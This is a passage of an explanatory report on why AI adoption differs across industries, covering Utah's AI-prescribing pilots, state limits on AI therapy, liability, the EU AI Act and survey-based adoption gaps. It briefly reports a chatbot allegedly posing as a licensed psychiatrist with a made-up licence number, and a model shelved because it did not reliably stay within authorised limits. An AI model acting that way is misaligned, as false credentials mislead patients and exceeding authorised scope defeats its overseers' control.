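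The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April it called for an immediate suspension. Utah kept the pilot going but dropped two drugs from the list and set up a joint working group with the board. In October it approved three more pilots. One of them, run by Nolla Health, lets AI write first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels after analysing photographs of the patient's face. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then check at least a tenth of prescriptions each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

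Nolla needs the state's approval to move to a new stage. Its AI must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95 percent of the time and must never miss a patient who should not get the drug. If it has no such misses in 100 cases, we can be 95 percent confident only that the miss rate is below about 3 percent, by the same calculation as for the bakery's photographs. No misses in all 500 cases would lower that limit to 0.6 percent. A limit that low may be enough for a cream whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but not for a drug that could stop a patient's heart.

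August AI, which renews existing prescriptions, has a longer trial. Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* reports that clinicians check August AI's first 250 renewals before they are issued and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, they must still check at least 5 percent in each class of drug. If regulators set the length of each trial by how much harm a drug can do, delays will differ between parts of medicine as well as between medicine and other fields.

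### Where states have said no

California has taken the opposite approach to Utah. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes California's new law, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing licensed clinical functions. Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026. Under the Illinois law, a licensed therapist can use AI for paperwork, but the AI cannot conduct therapy or make treatment decisions by itself.

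States can also apply existing licensing laws to AI products. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint against Character Technologies over a chatbot called Emilie. The board alleges that Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave a made-up licence number and offered to carry out assessments. The company replies that its characters are fictional and that it tells users so. If the board wins, a supplier may be liable for what its chatbot claims to be, even if the supplier never meant to offer medical care.

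Driverless taxis show how much permission for a single product can vary. California requires permits from two agencies, and in August 2023 it allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and the state suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks. In August 2025 New York City allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars, but only with a trained person behind the wheel. Waymo's cars already drove alone in San Francisco, and to do the same in New York they needed a change in the law, not better software.

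### Who pays for mistakes

Even where the law allows AI to act alone, an organisation may not want to risk it. Ignoring other costs, it gains from letting AI handle a case alone only if

saving per case > chance of a serious error × cost of that error.

Suppose AI saves a clinic $5 on each prescription renewal, but one renewal in 100,000 causes an injury that costs the clinic $1 million. The expected cost of injuries is $10 per renewal, so the clinic loses money. Now suppose AI saves a shop $5 on each product description, but one description in 100 leads to a $20 refund. The expected cost of refunds is 20 cents per description, so the shop comes out ahead even though its AI makes costly mistakes a thousand times as often. The clinic could therefore adopt AI years later than the shop, even if equally good models are available to both.

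Doctors make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would count only the extra harm that AI causes. If AI made fewer serious errors than doctors, total liability should fall. But the clinic might still hesitate to use AI if it had to pay for errors that the doctor's own insurance used to cover. Utah's agreements do not settle this, because they give companies no protection from lawsuits and do not change the standard of care.

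Organisations can be held responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. An airline can easily afford that sum, but the same principle would be much more expensive for a clinic.

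Some insurers are now trying to avoid these risks. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several types of business policy. It isn't clear how many policies contain such clauses. They would matter most to small organisations, since a single claim could ruin a small clinic, while a large hospital group can pay some claims itself. Insurers need a record of past losses to set prices. Pilots such as Utah's could provide one, so their results may affect uptake well beyond the states that run them.

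### Rules and decisions that affect every field

The European Union's AI Act contains both rules for particular fields and rules for suppliers of general models. It classes certain uses as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Suppliers of AI for these uses will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties do not apply to AI that writes advertisements. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Employers therefore have 16 more months to use AI for hiring without these rules, although cautious ones may wait to see what the rules will require.

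The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models separately. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from their suppliers, test the models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An order to withdraw a model could affect unrelated industries at once, with a hospital and a bakery in Paris losing access on the same day. Regulators of American power companies once had a similar effect on every kind of factory in a region.

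A supplier can also hold back a model voluntarily. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after company tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. That decision leaves customers in every field without the model, even those ready to use it.

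Suppose a software firm would benefit from a new model one month after its release and a hospital after 13 months. If the supplier delays the release by six months, they benefit 7 and 19 months after the planned release date, so the gap between them is still 12 months. The delay could narrow the gap if the hospital used the time to prepare its records and train its staff with an older model. If it completed six months of work this way, it would still benefit 13 months after the planned date, six months behind the software firm.

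Other restrictions by suppliers affect some fields more than others. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reports that only a small group of testers will get GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities. This may delay a security company but not a translator. OpenAI's usage policies have also prohibited tailored legal or medical advice since October 2025 unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Such restrictions can recreate the differences between fields that licensing laws cause, even where no such law applies.

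A hold by one supplier also has less effect if customers can get a similar model from another. Most translation work on OpenRouter already goes to models well behind the best, so holding back a new model hardly affects it. To delay every field by the same amount, a hold would have to cover all the leading suppliers and last until even undemanding users needed something better.

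## How unevenly AI has reached different fields so far

Although AI is delivered as software, some fields have so far adopted it much faster than others. At the end of 2025, about 37 percent of American firms in the information industry (mainly software, telecommunications and media) used AI, compared with 8 percent in accommodation and food services. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, takes these figures from a Census Bureau survey of employers.

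The size of the gap between fields depends on what researchers measure. If they count businesses that use AI, a hotel may be included because its owner had a chatbot answer a bad review, even if nobody else there works differently. They can also measure the number of workers who use AI, the hours those workers spend with it, the tasks they hand over to it completely, or its effect on output. Only the effect on output shows whether a field's delay is over, and it is the hardest to observe.

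### Firms and workers

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI "in any of its business functions". A hotel that used AI only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. By Allen's figures, the change in wording raised the share of firms reporting AI use from about 23 to 33 percent in professional services and from about 5 to 12 percent in manufacturing.

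Health care went from lagging other industries in AI use to being slightly ahead. Skilled Nursing News' *Nursing Homes Lag Other Health Care Settings in AI Adoption* (2025) reports a study of answers to the old question, which found that health care lagged. In the first survey with the new wording, 18.1 percent of health care and social assistance firms used AI, compared with 17.3 percent of all employers. By early October 2026, the figures were 27.6 and 24.6 percent (Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Clinics probably used AI more for letters and records than for treating patients.

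The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Census Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the next survey, health care's figure fell by three points while the national one barely moved. Sampling error could explain that, but comparisons are safest if they use only data up to early October.

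Surveys of workers give much higher figures than surveys of firms. The table shows Allen's figures for both alongside later Census figures from WeWork's *The New AI Divide*. The health care figure for 2025 is an average of four surveys Kent Applied lists, and the figure for manufacturing workers is calculated from the growth Allen reports.

| Industry | Firms, end of 2025 | Firms, July 2026 | Workers, November 2025 |
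|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 44% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 38% | 62% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 36% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | 29% | 58% |
| Health care and social assistance | 20% | 25% | – |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | – | 48% |
| Manufacturing | 12% | – | about 40% |
| Accommodation and food services | 8% | – | 21% |
| All industries | 18% | 22% | 41% |

About 14 percent of retail firms used AI in May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

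Surveys of workers find higher AI use than surveys of firms, partly because large firms use AI more and employ most workers. Workers also use AI without waiting for their employers to adopt it. The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* describes a 70-year-old Home Depot employee in Florida who consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour, when customers ask about electrical supplies he doesn't know well. A survey of workers would count him as an AI user even if his employer reported that it didn't use AI.

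Spending records and the Census survey largely agree on which industries use AI most and least but not on the order in between, so only the top and bottom of the ranking are fairly secure. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, on which of its customers pay for AI. Information and finance lead, and accommodation and food services come last, much as in the Census survey. But manufacturing and retail rank above health care in Ramp's data, while the Census survey puts both well below it. Ramp's data leave out free chatbots and AI features built into other software, which may matter more in a clinic than in a factory.

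### Hours, whole tasks and output

Use can be widespread and still take up little time. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Hours by industry would be a good way to compare fields, and frequency of use is a cruder substitute. In a Gallup survey reported by the Independent, about 30 percent of technology workers used AI daily, compared with 12 percent of all workers, a ratio of 2.5. For any use at work, the ratio between the information industry and all industries in the table is only 1.7. Gallup's survey and the one in the table define the leading field differently, but they suggest that the gap is wider for heavy use than for occasional use.

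Handing whole tasks to AI seems to be even more concentrated. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classified what people did with Anthropic's model Claude in its chat app and through the API. Coding was the largest use in both. Office and administrative tasks made up a larger share of API use than of app use, while education and writing made up a smaller share. The report counted a use as automation if the customer gave Claude a task to complete, with feedback only where needed. By this definition, 77 percent of business use through the API was automation, compared with about half of app use.

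These shares cover one supplier's customers in 2025, and Claude was especially popular with programmers. They also count tasks rather than industries, so the coding share includes work sent by a bank's programmers. In the index, the tasks that firms sent most often tended to cost more than the rarer ones, so price was probably not the main thing holding the rarer tasks back. Appel and colleagues point instead to missing context, and suggest that some firms may need to do expensive work on their data before a model can handle complex tasks.

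The Census survey also asked firms whether AI had taken over tasks. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports the national results for winter 2025–26. Nationally, 17.9 percent of firms used AI, and 10.1 percent of those said it had performed a task that an employee used to do. That is about 1.8 percent of all firms, and most of these firms said AI had replaced only a small number of tasks.

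AI's effects on output are too small to compare across fields. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms in their four countries used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the strict sense, then, the delay is not over for most firms in any of the four countries, and nobody can yet calculate how much the timing of effects differs between fields. Early adopters' plans are a poor guide to these differences. According to TechInformed, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries.

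### From percentages to years

The stagger in use is easier to estimate. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. If two industries follow the same curve but one started later, the gap between them in years is

(log odds of the leader − log odds of the follower) ÷ yearly growth rate.

At the end of 2025, 37% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 8% in accommodation and food services. The odds of use, meaning the share of firms that use AI divided by the share that don't, were 0.59 and 0.087. The natural logarithms of these odds differ by 1.91. On a logistic S-curve, the log odds rise by the same amount every year, and that amount is the growth rate.

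In the survey, the share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. That is an increase of 0.44 in the log odds over 0.88 years, or 0.5 a year. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that under the survey's old wording, the share rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, which is also 0.5 a year. At that rate, hotels and restaurants in late 2025 were about four years behind the information industry (1.91 ÷ 0.5 = 3.8).

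The same method works for other pairs of industries. The International AI Safety Report 2026 puts AI use at 18 percent in information and 1.4 percent in construction and agriculture, but these figures, which the Taipei Times (2024) reported that May, date from early 2024 and are based on the old question. Outside the United States, Milliyet's *Türkiye yapay zekayı en çok bilişimde, en az inşaatta kullanıyor* (2026) gives Turkish figures by industry and reports that the share of all firms using AI rose from 7.5 to 14 percent in a year.

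| Measure | Leader | Follower | Difference in log odds | Growth rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, early 2024, old question | Information, 18.1% | Construction and agriculture, 1.4% | 2.75 | 0.50 | 5.5 years |
| US firms, end of 2025 | Information, 37% | Accommodation and food, 8% | 1.91 | 0.50 | about 4 years |
| US workers, November 2025 | Information, 70% | Accommodation and food, 21% | 2.17 | 0.42 | about 5 years |
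| Turkish firms, 2026 | Telecoms, programming and computing, 63.7% | Construction, 6.9% | 3.16 | 0.70 | 4.5 years |

The first two rows don't show that the gap is closing, because they differ in both the question asked and the lagging industry. The wording alone can change the gap by about a year. Between professional services and manufacturing, the gap is 3.6 years with the old question and 2.5 years with the new one.

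The four-year gap is also subject to sampling error. Goldschlag puts the standard error for one industry in one survey at about 1 to 3 percentage points. If the true share in accommodation and food services were 6 percent instead of 8, the gap would be 4.4 years, and if it were 10 percent, the gap would be 3.3 years. The growth rate used to estimate the gap may also be too low. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to Ramp's data in 2025 and forecast a rise from nearly 40 percent to about 80 percent by 2028, which implies a rate between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.7, the gap would be less than three years.

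A more serious problem is that industries may not share one curve. Allen reports that AI use in finance rose by 9.3 percentage points, or 127 percent, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 7 to 17 percent. On that curve, this is a growth rate of 0.9, compared with a little under 0.6 for all firms. If AI use keeps growing faster in the leading industries, the others will adopt AI later than the formula predicts.

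Some industries may also level off well below 100 percent. Suppose that no more than 30 percent of hotels and restaurants will ever use AI. They have then covered 8 of those 30 points, so their odds are 8/22. At a rate of 0.5, they are only one year behind the information sector, even though most of them would never adopt AI. Firms' answers make such ceilings plausible. About 56 percent of American firms did not plan to use AI within six months, and WeWork reports that 61.6 percent of these said AI was not applicable to their business. That is about 35 percent of all firms. Some will change their minds as AI improves or a competitor finds a use for it, so today's answers are a weak guide to the final level.

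### The same gap with computers and motors

Computers can be compared on the same measure, the share of workers who use the technology at work. Goldschlag cites figures of 24.6 percent in 1984 and 49.8 percent in 1997, which imply that the log odds of use grew by just under 0.09 a year. These national figures don't show how far apart industries were. But at that rate, a gap in log odds as wide as today's gap in generative AI use between American workers in information and those in hotels and restaurants would have meant a lag of about 25 years for computers, compared with about five for generative AI.

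According to Devine, electric motors provided 25 percent of factory power in 1909 and 78 percent in 1929, a growth rate of about 0.12. At that rate, the gap of 1.91 between information firms and hotels would take 16 years to close. However, this comparison overstates AI's spread. A hotel with one chatbot account counts as a full user, while a factory with one motor and a hundred belts added almost nothing to the motors' share of power. The closest AI equivalent to that share would be the share of working hours in which people use AI. The executives in Yotzov's study used it for 1.5 hours a week, which is under 4 percent of a 40-hour week and below the motors' share in 1899.

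Robots are one of the few older technologies for which Goldschlag gives both an industry's rate of use and a wider average. In 2021, sixty years after a factory installed the first industrial robot, 12 percent of American manufacturing establishments used robots, compared with 31 percent in transportation equipment, the leading industry. The odds that an establishment used robots were therefore 3.3 times as high in that industry as in manufacturing overall. At the end of 2025, the odds that a firm used AI were 2.7 times as high in information, the leading industry for AI, as among all firms. AI's leading industry is thus nearly as far ahead of the average as the robots' was. The lag between industries in AI use is short mainly because use is growing fast in all of them. If growth slowed, the same relative gap would take longer to close.

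A stagger in use may not carry over to effects in any case, and with electric motors in American factories it largely did not.

### Which causes fit the pattern

Industries that depend on physical work tend to rank near the bottom in AI use. In the United States these include hotels, restaurants and construction, and in Turkey they include construction and transport. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, finds low use in construction, transport, warehousing, hotels and restaurants, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному*. Firms that use AI also tend to use it less for physical work than for office work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52 percent of American firms with AI use it for sales and marketing, while production, distribution and sourcing are among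 the least common uses.

Building is physical work, which explains why AI does little on a building site. It is a weaker explanation for why so few building firms use AI at all, because every builder also writes quotations and chases unpaid invoices, and a chatbot can help with both. An owner who spends an hour a week on paperwork may have little to gain from that help.

Physical work also can't explain the differences between office-based fields. In Turkey, 63.7 percent of firms in telecommunications, programming and computing use AI, compared with only 30.2 percent in finance and insurance, although both do most of their work at desks. This could be because models are better at programming, which would also be consistent with the concentration of API use in coding. Familiarity could explain the gap equally well, since programmers would probably try new software early even if it were no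 better at their work than at anyone else's. In the United States, the gap is much smaller, at 44 percent in information and 36 percent in finance, which suggests that models' ability doesn't have a large effect on whether firms use AI at all. It may have more effect on how much work firms give to AI.

Firm size explains less of the unevenness than industry does. Willison finds that AI use averaged 40.7 percent among American firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1 percent among those with five to nine in the six surveys up to early October 2026. By the same formula, the larger firms are about two years ahead, half the gap between information and hotels. In Turkey, the gap between firms with at least 250 employees and those with 10 to 49 is also about two years, compared with 4.5 years between industries. The FRED Blog likewise concludes that industry matters much more than size.

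Size also cannot explain why AI use differs between small firms in different fields. WeWork reports that 28.7 percent of the smallest real estate firms use AI, twice the average for retailers of all sizes. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* describes a survey of small-business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme. Those selling services had adopted AI earlier and used it more deeply than those selling products. The owners surveyed are more likely than most small-business owners to use AI, with 86 percent doing so.

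Firm size could matter more later. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) summarises an OECD projection that large firms' AI use in 2030 could still be nearly 80 percent above the average for all firms, even as small firms catch up in cloud computing.

Regulation explains these differences least well. Finance is among the most heavily regulated industries, yet it is one of the top three in AI use, and health care is slightly above average. Nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, according to Kent Applied, though medical device law and privacy law apply to both. However, these surveys count a doctor's chatbot, which needs no product approval, the same as a sepsis alarm, which does. A hospital that had waited three years to install the alarm would still be counted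 as using AI from the first month its staff drafted letters with it.
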